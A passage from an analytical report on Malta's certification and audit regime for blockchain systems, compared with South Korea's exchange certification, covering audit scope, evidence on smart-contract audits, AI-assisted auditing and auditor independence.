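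Malta's reputation may also have discouraged foreign companies. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. A certificate from a Maltese authority was presumably worth less to a foreign investor while the country was on the list. But the scheme seems to have been struggling before then. KPMG's registration had run out a month earlier, and the MDIA had been trying to lower the barriers to entry since the summer of 2020. Earlier scandals, including the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia and the political crisis that followed, could already have damaged the country's reputation.

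There is better evidence that cost was a problem, because the MDIA itself said so in 2020. For a small developer, 45,000 euros might be a programmer's annual salary, and the audit fee was extra. But judging by the sandbox figures for 2025, cheaper options did not attract many applicants. The comparison is imperfect, since the sandbox offered guidance rather than a full certificate, but it suggests that lower prices alone would not have been enough.

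The scheme may also have turned away some of its most likely customers. Under an MDIA guide published in Malta Employers' *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Services*, applications were outside the authority's remit if they related to activities licensed by another regulator, such as the MFSA or the gambling regulator. Crypto exchanges and online casinos handle large sums for the public, so they have good reason to want outside assurance. If the MDIA applied this rule strictly, it was left mostly with systems that no other regulator supervised.

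It may not have done so. In the MaltaCEOs article, the MDIA recommended that other regulators require its certificate as a condition of their licences, and gave blockchain systems in finance as an example. That would make little sense if such systems could never be certified. Perhaps the rule changed, or the MDIA meant only that the other regulator had to deal with the application first. Either way, a company that read both documents could reasonably have been unsure whether it could apply.

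The most convincing explanation is that a certificate gave its holder very little legal benefit. The MDIA guide says the benefit of certification is that it "will instil confidence" that a system functions as intended. It mentions no activity that only certified systems could carry out. The camera company could launch its payment contract without a certificate and serve the same customers. With a certificate, it would have to pay fees, report changes to its code and keep a technical administrator, and it could lose a lawsuit if the code did not match its English description.

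A certificate would still have been worth buying if customers had looked for it. Safety marks on electrical goods work partly because shoppers and retailers recognise them. Few people outside Malta had probably heard of the MDIA's certificate in 2019, since few systems, if any, had been certified. Brincat said the MDIA hoped certification would become an industry standard, but nothing obliged developers or their customers to treat it as one.

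The MDIA deliberately kept certification voluntary, arguing that the regulator in charge of a sector could best judge which systems were risky enough to need a certificate. Demand therefore depended partly on what other authorities required. The health authority apparently required an audit of COVID Alert Malta, the country's contact-tracing app. MITA's *Annual Report 2020* lists the app among the pandemic projects that MITA, the government's IT agency, supported. It is not clear who did the audit, what it found or whether a certificate followed. People were being asked to install the app during an epidemic, so the authority responsible for it had a strong interest in outside assurance, whether or not the developers would have paid for it themselves. The MFSA had a similar interest in the software of the crypto businesses it licensed, and it made audits compulsory for them.

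## What happened where outside audits were compulsory?

Unlike the camera company, which could operate without a certificate, a crypto exchange in Malta needed an audit because the MFSA, the financial regulator, made one a condition of its licence. South Korea went further in 2021, when it told exchanges to get a security certificate from the state or close.

### Malta's audit rule

Malta's Virtual Financial Assets Act contained little about software audits. It required a licence holder's auditor to report each year on the firm's systems and security protocols, in whatever format the MFSA chose. The MFSA put the detailed requirements in its own rulebook, which it could change without going back to Parliament.

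In May 2019 The Malta Independent described systems audits as mandatory for companies issuing new crypto assets and firms providing crypto services. Five months later the MFSA consulted on what to require of different service providers. Its *Consultation Document on Circular to Virtual Financial Asset Service Providers* (2019) proposed that every applicant, even one with no blockchain system, hire an auditor from the MDIA's register, on the grounds that an auditor had to understand blockchain systems, conventional IT and how the two interact.

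After hearing from the industry, the MFSA decided that this would be disproportionate. Its *Circular to Virtual Financial Asset Service Providers* (2019) instead set out two kinds of audit, starting on 1 February 2020. Its *Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook* (2019) gives the details.

| | Systems audit | IT audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who needed it | Firms that ran an innovative technology arrangement (ITA), or whose systems interacted with one, for example through a wallet | All other applicants and licence holders |
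| Who could do it | An auditor on the MDIA's register | Any auditor to whom the MFSA did not object |
| Yardstick | The MDIA's audit guidelines and the MFSA's cybersecurity guidance | Recognised national or international standards and any MFSA guidelines |
| Who received the report | The MFSA, with a copy to the MDIA | The MFSA |
| When | With the application, then every year | With the application, then every year |

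An exchange that kept its customers' bitcoin in a wallet would need a systems audit, while a consultant who only emailed clients advice about which coins to buy might need only an IT audit. The IT auditor had to confirm in the report that the firm's systems did not interact with an ITA, so a firm could not choose the lighter audit just by describing itself favourably. But the rule did not require the IT auditor to know much about blockchains.

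Both kinds of auditor had to report serious breaches straight to the MFSA, which could order another audit by a different auditor at any time. Firms also had to keep a "live audit log" that followed the MDIA's guidelines for forensic nodes, and appoint someone senior enough to deal with questions about how the system had behaved.

The MFSA used the MDIA's auditors and checklists but decided on licences itself. An exchange that passed its audit did not receive a certificate.

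### Few applications and, at first, no licences

Firms already providing crypto services when the Act took effect on 1 November 2018 could carry on, but had to notify the MFSA and apply for a licence within twelve months. Lovin Malta's *Malta Has Yet To License A Single Crypto Company* (2020) gives the MFSA's figures for 21 January 2020, nearly three months after that period ended. The agents through whom firms had to apply had submitted 34 letters of intent and eight formal applications. The MFSA had not approved any of them.

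About six months after the deadline, the MFSA named 57 firms that had used the transitional arrangement but had sent neither a letter of intent nor a notice that they were stopping. According to MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop*, only 26 firms had begun to apply, and the MFSA still hadn't licensed any. On these figures, 57 of 83 firms, or 69 per cent, had dropped out. Binance, a large exchange that Malta had often mentioned when promoting itself, never applied for a licence and set up only back-office work there.

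Some of the 57 firms may have had little business to give up. A company could enter the transition simply by notifying the MFSA, so the list probably includes some that were keeping their options open.

The audit is unlikely to have driven many of them away. The letter of intent came at the start of the process, before an applicant had to produce an audit report. Firms in the transition, and others that applied before February 2020, did not have to submit their first report until six months after they received a licence or started business, whichever came first.

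Firms may still have worried about having to pay for an audit eventually. A firm deciding whether to apply in early 2019, before the MFSA offered the extra time, may have expected to pay for one up front. But the audit was one of many expenses. Applicants also needed a registered agent, a Maltese company, minimum capital, indemnity insurance, and owners and managers who could pass the MFSA's checks.

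Industry complaints were about the licence as a whole. Lovin Malta quoted Leon Siegmund, a board member of the Malta Blockchain Association, calling it "too expensive". He argued that because Malta was a small market, the licence had little value as long as holders could not use it to serve customers elsewhere in Europe. A cheaper audit would not have given them access to those customers.

The extra time for audits had created a long gap in coverage by the time the MFSA granted its first licences, in the first half of 2021. An exchange might have opened before November 2018 and got its licence in April 2021. If the MFSA counted the six months from the licence, the first audit report was due in October 2021. The exchange could therefore have served customers for almost three years under a law that required audits before any auditor reported on its software.

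### The proposal to require certificates

On 10 March 2021, the MFSA and the MDIA jointly proposed to go beyond audits and make certification compulsory, a possibility the MFSA had raised in October 2019. Under the MFSA's *Consultation Document on ITA Certification with MDIA* (2021), every licensed firm that ran an ITA would need an MDIA certificate for that part of its technology.

When the MFSA (2021) announced the plan, it quoted Herman Ciappara, its head of virtual financial assets, as saying that certification would provide "an additional layer of assurance". The plan would also have given the MDIA customers who had to apply, which it lacked. The proposal suggests that both authorities thought a business with an MFSA licence could be certified, even though the MDIA guide put licensed activities outside its remit.

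The authorities tried to keep the cost down. The MDIA would waive its certification fees for the first two years, though firms would still have to pay for the audit. A firm could run its live audit log and its forensic node on the same machine, and an existing employee could register as the technical administrator.

An applicant that failed to get a certificate could not complete the licensing process. The MDIA would give it a plan for fixing the problems, and the MFSA could shelve the application if the firm repeatedly failed to follow the plan. A licensed firm that failed might have to stop all its crypto business.

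Under the timetable, a licence holder could gain up to nine months by claiming to be unsure whether its technology was an ITA. A firm that knew it ran an ITA had three months to get its certificate, provided that the audit found no major problems. A firm that believed it had no ITA had three months to obtain a ruling from the MDIA, and another nine months to get certified if the MDIA disagreed.

The proposal seems to have lapsed, and the MFSA apparently chose to keep the audits without requiring certification. The revision log in its *Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook* (2024) goes back to February 2019, and no entry in it mentions compulsory certification. In July 2021, about three months after the consultation closed, the MFSA added a rule on submitting systems audit reports, and in October it revised the rule on live audit logs.

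The reason is unclear, but the shrinking register of auditors may have contributed. The European Commission had also proposed an EU-wide crypto law in September 2020, so a separate Maltese requirement might not have lasted long.

The decision mattered more to customers than to the MFSA, which received the auditor's report either way. A certificate would have appeared in a public register, where an exchange's customers could have looked up what it covered.

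### What the EU's rules kept

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) began to apply to crypto service providers on 30 December 2024. The MFSA prepared for it by changing its rules more than a year ahead. Its *Consultation on Changes to Chapter 3 of the Virtual Financial Assets Rulebook* (2023), which lasted eleven days, proposed removing the systems audit and moving the auditor's duties into the section on IT audits.

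The MFSA's *Circular to VFA Service Providers on Updates to Chapter 3* (2023) put the audit changes into effect on 1 January 2024. Finance Malta's *The MFSA Publishes Circular To VFA Service Providers* (2024) lists the systems audit as a "removal" and the IT audit as an update. Since then, every applicant has needed an IT auditor, even if it doesn't use a blockchain. The MFSA can still object to the choice of auditor or ask for a second opinion.

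Malta therefore kept compulsory outside audits but dropped the requirement designed for blockchains, which was that an exchange hire a firm whose experts had passed the MDIA's assessment. A good IT auditor may still bring in someone who can read a smart contract, but that now depends on the auditor's judgement and the standard it follows. The change also left the MDIA's registered auditors with less work, which may have further reduced their number.

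EU law requires less than Malta did when a firm applies for a licence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/305* (European Commission, 2025), as reproduced by Springlex (2025), requires applicants for a MiCA licence to describe their security arrangements and, "if available", a cybersecurity audit by an outside auditor. A firm that has never had such an audit can still apply. A separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires crypto firms to test their systems but generally allows independent in-house staff to do it.

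The MFSA also planned to drop its systems auditor requirements for issuers, according to Mondaq's *MFSA launches consultation process covering Chapter 2 of the VFA Rulebook*. Issuers would instead include information about any technology audit in their whitepaper, where investors could see whether an audit had taken place and decide how much that mattered.

The MFSA said it made these changes to align with MiCA, and did not argue that the audits had failed. Malta dropped other requirements at the same time. Mondaq's *Maltese Parliament approves updates to the VFA Act ahead of MiCA* describes a 2024 amendment that ended the duty to apply through an agent. That change needed an Act of Parliament, whereas the MFSA could abolish the systems audit by editing its rulebook.

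### South Korea's security certificate

South Korea had a much larger domestic crypto market, and its government used a different kind of assessor. A revised law on reporting financial transactions took effect on 25 March 2021 and gave exchanges six months to comply. According to Forkast's *Black Friday in South Korea*, the two main requirements were a certificate for the exchange's information security management system (ISMS) and a partnership with a Korean bank so that customers could deposit and withdraw money.

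The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), a state body, granted the certificates. In Malta, the exchange hired a private auditor and the MFSA relied on that auditor's report. Certification took three to six months, according to Forkast's *South Korea unveils crypto exchange death note*. Less than a month before the 24 September deadline, 24 exchanges had not applied.

In mid-September, Fortune (2021) reported that 28 of the country's 63 exchanges had certificates. On 22 September the country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2021), published figures on what was happening to the exchanges. The table combines those figures with Forkast's earlier count of exchanges that had not applied.

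| Position of the exchange | Number | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate and bank partner | 4 | It could continue trading in Korean won. |
| Certificate but no bank partner | 24 | It announced an end to trading in won. |
| Applied for a certificate without success | 14 | Most had closed or announced that they would. |
| Had not applied by late August | 24 | It had too little time left to get a certificate. |

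The rows add up to 66, three more than Fortune's total, presumably because the counts come from different weeks or cover slightly different groups of firms. According to another notice from the FSC (2021) on the same day, six firms had filed for registration. The regulators had approved one, an exchange called Upbit.

Unlike the Maltese figures, these show the effect of each requirement separately. An exchange without a security certificate could have to close altogether. Of the 28 exchanges that were certified, 24 still had to stop trading in won because of the bank requirement. Their customers could still swap one cryptocurrency for another, but could no longer pay in won or cash out through the exchange.

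It is harder to tell whether certification separated safe exchanges from unsafe ones. Some of the 14 unsuccessful applicants may have had weak security, while others may have applied too late for KISA to finish assessing them. The exchanges that never applied may have been badly run, or may have concluded that no bank would work with them, so a certificate would be a waste of money.

Still, the threat of closure pushed South Korean exchanges to get certified. Nearly half had certificates by the deadline, whereas the MFSA had not licensed a single firm by the end of Malta's transition. Market size probably explains much of the difference. A Korean exchange with Korean customers had a business to lose, but a foreign company that had recently registered in Malta could go elsewhere. Malta's rules were also more demanding in other respects, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds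 of assessment.

### Losses at certified exchanges

Upbit, the first exchange to win approval under the Korean rules, lost crypto assets worth about 44.5 billion won (roughly 30 million dollars) in a theft on 27 November 2025. The company promised to cover its customers' losses from its own funds. It later announced that an emergency review had found a flaw in its wallet system that might have let an attacker work out the private keys that control the assets by studying Upbit's transactions on the public blockchain.

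In February 2026 Bithumb, another of the four exchanges that had kept trading in won, mistakenly credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoin, far more than it owned. It had meant to give them small cash prizes in a promotion. Bithumb reversed nearly all of the payments, but some customers had already sold part of what they received.

Forkast describes the ISMS certificate as evidence that a business can protect its users' information. Upbit's flaw seems to fall within that scope, since keys are among the most sensitive information an exchange holds. But to confirm that a company stores its keys safely and controls who uses them, an assessor need not test the mathematics of the program that signs each transaction. If the flaw was in that program, Upbit could have followed every certified procedure and still exposed its keys.

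Bithumb's error had more to do with payment controls. If staff can credit customers with coins the company does not have, the system needs a limit on payments and a check against actual holdings. A security assessor might notice that these are missing, but so might an accountant, and an information security certificate does not clearly guarantee either. Customers who see that an exchange has state certification are unlikely to distinguish between information security and payment controls.

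Financial regulators sent inspectors to both exchanges. This was sensible, because an inspector who arrives after a failure can ask about the particular program or payment that went wrong, while an assessor who comes beforehand has to decide where to look across a whole company.

### Who gets examined, and how closely

More firms faced an outside examiner when audits were compulsory. Malta's voluntary scheme may have certified nobody, while every crypto business licensed by the MFSA had to submit an audit report to it each year. In South Korea, at least 42 exchanges applied for a certificate, counting the 28 that got one and the 14 that did not. Many probably would not have applied if they could have stayed open without one.

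The legal duty is better documented than the work the auditors did. The MFSA's rules set out who had to submit a report and by when, but they don't show how many reports arrived, how many faults the auditors found or whether firms fixed them. An auditor who reads a contract line by line and one who mainly checks office procedures could both meet the deadline. Making the audit compulsory does not make it more thorough, and it may attract firms that want the cheapest report the regulator will accept.

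An audit also stays compulsory only as long as the regulator wants it. The MFSA's revised systems audit took effect in February 2020 and ended in January 2024. Firms that received their licences in 2021 and took the full six months allowed for their first report had time for perhaps two or three annual audits.

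## How much could the audits show?

When an exchange gave the MFSA a clean audit report, it meant that the auditor had compared the exchange's claims about its system with evidence about that system and found no serious mismatch. What a customer could safely conclude depended on how deeply the auditor had looked and on what the exchange had chosen to claim.

### What an auditor's opinion meant

Maltese auditors had to follow ISAE 3000, a general standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for accountants, though the MDIA accepted systems auditors who were not accountants. A firm could use the standard to check a factory's emissions figures or a company's claims about its software.

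Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an auditor typically gathers evidence on whether someone else's statement contains a material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to its readers. In Malta, the audited company made that statement. The MDIA's *Chapter 1 Systems Auditors Guidelines* (2018), draft rules issued with Circular No.1, required the company to state in writing that it had described its system fairly and designed suitable safeguards. The criteria came from the MDIA's list of control objectives.

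ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor keeps working until the risk of wrongly approving a misstatement is "acceptably low", and then gives a positive opinion, such as "the description is fair". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything they found suggested a material error. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares reasonable assurance to a full audit of a company's accounts and limited assurance to a lighter review. At the camera company, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the programmers and read their test results. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would probably also run test sales, including one in which the courier never reports a delivery.

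The MDIA asked for reasonable assurance that a system was fit for its declared purposes and had its declared qualities. Reasonable assurance is the higher level of assurance, but it is not a guarantee. Its definition gives no percentage for an acceptably low risk, so two competent auditors might stop work at different points.

The standard defines evidence as any information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, and it requires both enough evidence and good enough evidence. A hundred screenshots of successful refunds, all supplied by the camera company, would be weak evidence. A refund that the auditor triggers on the real code is much better, though it tests only one route through the program.

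Companies also had a large say in what the auditor examined. Under the MDIA's draft, the company set the boundaries of the system and decided whether to include its subcontractors. It could declare some control objectives irrelevant, as long as the report explained why. It could also attach unaudited information, which the auditor had to read for inconsistencies but did not have to test. Someone who knew only that the company had passed would not know about these choices.

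Finally, the auditor's opinion rested partly on the work of technical experts, some of them subcontractors. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 as part of a project on the use of external experts. The amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### A contract that passes and still loses money

In 2019, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority said its certification ensured that systems "behave and have the qualities identified in their Blueprint". The first item on its checklist was a code review to confirm that the system worked as described in the blueprint. This review would catch the camera company's faulty fourteen-day clock, because the code doesn't match the blueprint, but it would miss a dangerous design that the company had described accurately.

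Suppose the camera company launches a second contract, which lends money to dealers. A dealer who pledges crypto tokens can borrow up to half their value. The code takes that value from the latest trade on a named exchange, as the blueprint specifies.

Few people trade the token on that exchange. A dealer who owns 100,000 tokens, worth one euro each, buys a few more there for ten euros each. The contract now values the dealer's pledged tokens at a million euros and lends the dealer 500,000, which the dealer never repays. The company is left with tokens worth 100,000 euros and has lost 400,000, although the code followed the blueprint throughout.

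A good auditor might still have objected. The MDIA's checklist included a separate security review of the code and a check on whether the company had identified threats from outside suppliers, which could include the exchange. The auditor could also have argued that a lending contract this easy to rob was not fit for its purpose. But the security review followed a guide to secure coding, and the flaw here is in the economics. A company with a sound procedure for listing threats could still miss this one. The audit would have caught the problem only if somebody on the team had thought about how thinly the token traded.

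Thefts of this kind are common. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) counts 43 price manipulation incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of about $666 million.

### The quality of Maltese audits

The MDIA could inspect and remove auditors. It was also to receive a copy of every systems audit report, whichever regulator had asked for the audit, so that it could monitor quality. It is unclear whether the MDIA ever rejected a report, reprimanded an auditor or carried out a quality review. The reports went to the regulators, and customers apparently had no right to see them.

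Anyone could confirm that an auditor's certificate was genuine, because the MDIA published a digital fingerprint of each certificate and recorded it on the Bitcoin blockchain, according to Business Today's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies fifth systems auditor for innovative technologies*. This check proved that the MDIA had approved the firm, but it did not cover the firm's later work.

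The shrinking register is also hard to interpret, because most firms probably left for lack of work, but the MDIA may have found fault with some.

To judge the auditors, an outsider would need a list of the systems they examined, their reports, and a record of what later went wrong. Even then, there may have been too few audits to learn much. Suppose the auditors approved twenty systems and none later failed. If one approved system in ten had a serious fault that was bound to surface, a group of twenty would still have no failures about one time in eight. Some of the evidence may also be gone. Auditors had to keep their files for only five years, so a firm that signed a report in 2020 could have thrown out its working papers in 2025.

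### Were audited projects safer?

Much more data exists on private audits of smart contracts, which developers buy outside any state scheme, but these audits are an imperfect substitute for the Maltese ones. Private auditors usually produce a list of faults ranked by severity, whereas a Maltese auditor gave a formal opinion that also covered staff, procedures and suppliers. Private auditors need no licence and follow no generally accepted standard. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026), in *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, propose a common model for audit reports, partly so that researchers can compare auditors. Studies of private audits are therefore most informative about code review, which was only one part of the Maltese audit.

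The most thorough comparison is *Auditing Smart Contracts*, by Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025). It covers 4,108 projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), where smart contracts provide services such as lending and trading. The projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and 46 per cent had hired an auditor beforehand. About 4 per cent were hacked within six months of launch.

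In the raw data, audited projects were more likely to be hacked. Projects that hold more money or have riskier designs are more likely to buy an audit, and they also attract more thieves, so this does not mean that audits cause hacks. Landsman and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They first matched audited projects with similar unaudited ones and found no significant difference in the number of hacks or the size of the losses.

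Landsman and colleagues then looked for something that led projects to get audited without otherwise affecting their security. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had been audited. The audit rate among projects governed by their token holders then rose by about 11 percentage points relative to other projects. If audits prevented many hacks, these projects should have become noticeably safer, but the researchers found no significant effect.

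Neither test proves that audits are useless. Only about 200 of the projects were hacked, and the FBI's advice had a modest influence, so the tests could easily miss a moderate benefit. They also treat a hurried scan and a month of expert work the same. And the sample contains only projects that launched, so it leaves out audits that protected customers by finding a flaw so serious that the developers gave up.

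Landsman and colleagues report better results for top-tier auditors, which they define as the three with the largest recent market share, but their evidence is mixed. When they compared audited projects with each other and corrected for selection, the clients of top-tier firms did no better than the rest. Another test used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers who published their code became less likely to hire a top-tier firm after the release, presumably because they could check more of the code themselves. In this test, top-tier clients suffered fewer hacks. But the test assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks only by changing who hired which auditor, and thieves could also use ChatGPT to study published code. The estimate is also implausibly large. If the model is linear, as its equations suggest, the estimate implies that hiring a top-tier firm would cut the probability of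 a hack by 171 percentage points.

A further test, based on which blockchains each project used, also favoured the top-tier firms, but their advantage is less certain than the finding that being audited at all made no measurable difference. In another version of its abstract, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024) calls the evidence "descriptive" and does not mention fewer hacks among top-tier clients.

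The study also covers bug bounties, in which a project pays independent researchers for each flaw they find after launch. Projects that adopted a bounty programme had fewer and smaller losses in the following months. Unlike an audit before launch, a bounty programme continues while the code changes.

### Losses outside the audit's scope

The results are weak partly because thieves often attack something the auditor never examined. Beyer compared 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms with 218 thefts and other exploits, which cost about 7.8 billion dollars in total. Flaws in program logic, poor code quality and unchecked inputs made up 37.6 per cent of the auditors' findings but caused 3.8 per cent of the losses. Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes caused about half of the losses and barely appeared in the audit reports.

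Part of this gap may reflect well on auditors. When they report a logic error before launch, the developer can fix it before anyone loses money. They can't prevent key theft in the same way, because the code doesn't show where a company keeps its keys or who can be tricked into using them.

Of the 218 incidents, 105 (48 per cent) hit projects that had already had at least one public audit. That is close to the share of audited projects in Landsman and colleagues' sample, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because Beyer's figures include centralised exchanges and cover a different period. Their similarity therefore does not show that audits made no difference.

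Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, asked more directly whether auditors had examined the part that failed. They collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and, for each one, read every public audit report they could find that predated the attack.

| Had an auditor examined the part that failed? | Incidents | Losses (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
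| No, it was outside the scope of every known audit | 46 | 681 |
| Yes, it was within the scope of at least one | 20 | 35 |
| There was an audit, but its scope was unclear | 2 | 5 |
| No audit found | 35 | 109 |
| Not known whether there was an audit | 32 | 109 |

Two thefts account for most of the losses in the top row. Without them, failures outside the audit's scope still make up 72 per cent of the losses at audited projects.

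One of the two was at Drift Protocol, a trading platform that lost 285 million dollars. The attackers gained control of the administrator keys and used them to choose the collateral and price-feed settings. Like the dealer in the lending example, they profited because the contract relied on prices they controlled. With administrator powers, they did not need to find a fault in the contract's code.

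The largest crypto theft on record, at the exchange Bybit in February 2025, also bypassed audited code. Bybit lost about $1.4 billion from a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. According to Beyer, the attackers used phishing to get the approvers to accept a disguised upgrade to the wallet's contract. Auditors had reviewed the contract but not the interface people used to approve changes to it.

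Beyer, Gattermayer and Kalivoda each work for an audit firm, and their industry benefits from the verdict "outside the scope" because it clears the auditor. Gattermayer and colleagues also had only one person classify each case, and they acknowledge that their data cannot measure how well audits work, since it leaves out projects that nobody attacked. But the accounts of Drift and Bybit do not depend on these classifications, and in both cases people who relied on the word "audited" would have misjudged the danger.

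The 20 failures within the audits' scope are harder for auditors to explain. Half of those audits were at least 18 months old, so the projects' surroundings may have changed since, but at three projects the audit was less than six months old.

The Maltese checklist was broader than a typical private audit, at least on paper. It covered who could access a system, how the company approved changes and whether it supervised its suppliers. An auditor who followed it at Bybit would have had reason to ask how people approved upgrades. But the theft from Upbit, a state-certified exchange, suggests that finding a procedure's weak point is harder than asking about the procedure.

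### Auditing with AI

Software that searches code for known kinds of flaws predates current AI models and had serious limits. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) examined 127 real attacks and found that only 32 involved any of the 14 types of flaw it covered. AI models can also look for mistakes that nobody has catalogued.

By early 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec had created EVMbench to measure how well AI agents find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. The best agent found 45.6 per cent of the flaws, and agents exploited up to 72.2 per cent of a selected group. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, objected that the test covered only 14 agent set-ups and took its flaws from auditing contests. In a new test with recent attacks, which the models could not have seen in training,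 the agents were less successful at real exploits, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026). The researchers concluded that AI complements human reviewers, but they tested the models of March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

Some auditors combine AI with mechanical checks. The audit firm Trail of Bits released a tool in which a model labels each quantity in a program with its unit, and ordinary software then looks for mismatches, such as adding euros to tokens. The tool found 93 per cent of errors in a test drawn from real audits, compared with 50 per cent for a model given basic instructions.

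A more ambitious method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range. Unlike a test, which shows what happens in one sale, a proof can cover all possible sales. Writing such proofs has traditionally been slow work for experts. AI is well suited to it because, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, a small, reliable program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again.

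The software company Galois, in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of formal verification, which would make it cheaper and let non-experts use it. Galois cites mathematics, where AI systems have helped solve long-standing problems and translated human proofs into a form a computer can check. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that the code it wrote is correct than have people review that code. Both arguments concern ordinary programs, which, unlike trained AI models, behave as their code specifies.

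Proofs reduce the need to trust whoever does the checking. A customer can run the proof checker too, so it matters less that the developer supplied the proof. But someone independent still has to check whether the developer proved the right thing. The camera company could prove that its lending contract never lends more than half the reported value of a pledge. The proof would be valid, but the dealer could still take 500,000 euros. A limit based on the token's true market value would prevent this, but the program has access only to the price that the exchange reports.

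AI also makes it easier to repeat a review. Thieves can run new models on contracts that auditors approved years ago, and may find flaws that the auditors missed. Developers can also recheck their contracts each time a stronger model comes out. Few could afford to do that when every review took a team of specialists several weeks.

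## Who did the auditors answer to?

An auditor who finds a serious fault must also be willing to report it. A Maltese systems auditor had duties to the MDIA, which could remove it from the register, and had to report serious breaches at crypto businesses to the MFSA. But the company being audited chose the auditor and paid its fee.

### Capture and the conditions for it

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it supervises at the public's expense. Documenting it requires showing what the regulator did, such as writing a rule so loose that every firm would pass, or ignoring faults it knew about. Close contacts with the industry make capture more likely but don't prove it, because many regulators that do their job well have them too.

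Auditors can also favour their clients even when the regulator is not at fault. A strict and honest regulator will still make bad decisions if the reports it receives are false.

There seems to be no official finding that either happened in Malta's certification scheme. The rules and some of the relationships are public, and they show where pressure could have come from but not whether anyone gave in to it.

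### Choosing and paying the auditor

The MDIA told companies they could engage any registered auditor "of their choice". Suppose the camera company asks all five registered firms for a quote. Four want three weeks to test the code, and the fifth offers to finish in one. The company has a reason to hire the fifth, and the other four learn to promise a quicker audit next time. The least thorough firm gets the work, even though nobody has asked for a dishonest report. Because the company needs a new audit every year, the firm also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

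The MDIA's draft rules (2018) covered some conflicts of interest. An auditor had one if, in the previous twelve months, it had given the company consultancy, accounting or internal audit services, worked on its systems or helped with its application. Work by affiliated firms could also count. The independence rules also applied to each technical expert on the audit, including subcontractors.

The twelve-month rule also limited what an auditor could sell afterwards. A firm that audited the camera company in March and sold it consultancy in June could not do the next annual audit. But the rule did not address the audit fee, which the firm would keep earning only if the client hired it again.

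The MDIA had to approve each appointment, but a company could still pick the most lenient of the qualified firms. If a company dropped its auditor after a bad report, the MDIA would know, because it had to approve the replacement. The MDIA also made the final decision on each certificate, but it relied on the auditor for technical questions, so a lenient report could have got through unless an official had the code examined again.

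The auditor's size probably mattered too. A firm like KPMG gets a tiny part of its income from one crypto client, and a scandal would cost it far more than it earns from the audit. A small specialist depends more on each client. But a large firm might also hope to sell the client many other services.

The register has shrunk to one auditor, so companies can no longer shop around for a lenient one. But the MDIA would find it hard to strike off that auditor, because no one else could do the audits.

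### BDO and KPMG

In May 2019 BDO was the only firm approved both as a systems auditor and as an agent guiding crypto businesses through the MFSA's licensing process, according to The Malta Independent. Its chief executive in Malta, Mark Attard, said the firm could now support the industry "into its next stage of growth". By 2021 BDO Malta was also an approved systems and compliance auditor for the gambling regulator.

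An agent wants the client to get its licence, while an auditor may have to report something that prevents it. If BDO had done both jobs for one exchange, it would have examined an application it had helped prepare. The twelve-month rule appears to have forbidden this, because it covered help with applications and BDO's auditor was a subsidiary of the same group. There is no sign that BDO broke the rule. Holding both approvals could still have affected its judgement more generally, since a firm known for tough audits might attract fewer licensing clients.

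KPMG was connected to the MDIA itself. In April 2021 Ellul and colleagues published their paper presenting Malta's certification scheme for AI. Three of the six authors were the MDIA's chairperson, chief executive and chief regulatory officer. Two others worked for KPMG in Malta, one as a partner. KPMG was then a registered systems auditor, and its registration was due to expire about five weeks later. The paper recommended that other regulators make technology audits compulsory where they saw a need, which would have meant more work for registered auditors.

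This shows that the regulator and an auditor were close, but it doesn't show misconduct. The paper lists everyone's employer on its first page. In a country as small as Malta, few people understand both auditing and new software, and officials would write worse rules if they never spoke to the people who do this work. The risk is that an official may later have to reprimand a firm whose staff are colleagues and co-authors. It is unknown whether this ever happened.

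### A regulator with two jobs

The MDIA had to promote the technologies it regulated. The Parliament of Malta wanted the sector regulated "in full respect of the importance of not hindering innovation". The authority had to encourage new technology for as many uses as possible, advise the minister on planning the industry's development and investigate practices that harmed consumers. The MDIA's *Legislation* page still describes the Act as supporting both development and regulation.

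Stephen McCarthy, then the MDIA's chief executive, spoke as both regulator and promoter in one interview, published in MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit*. He said that strict guidelines were necessary because software often fails to do what its makers claim. He also said he was "convinced crypto is there to stay" and that widespread use was only a matter of time.

A far-sighted promoter has good reason to be strict, because if a certified contract had lost its users' money, the certificate would have become worthless and Malta's reputation would have suffered. But that damage might come years later, while a minister notices immediately if nobody applies. The temptation to approve a doubtful system would have been greatest when applicants were scarce, as they were for most of the scheme's life.

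The accounts suggest that this pressure was more likely to come from the government than from applicants. The MDIA earned 5 per cent or less of its revenue from its own operations in 2021 and 2022, so losing a customer would have cost it little. It depended on public funding, and the government had publicly staked its reputation on attracting the blockchain industry.

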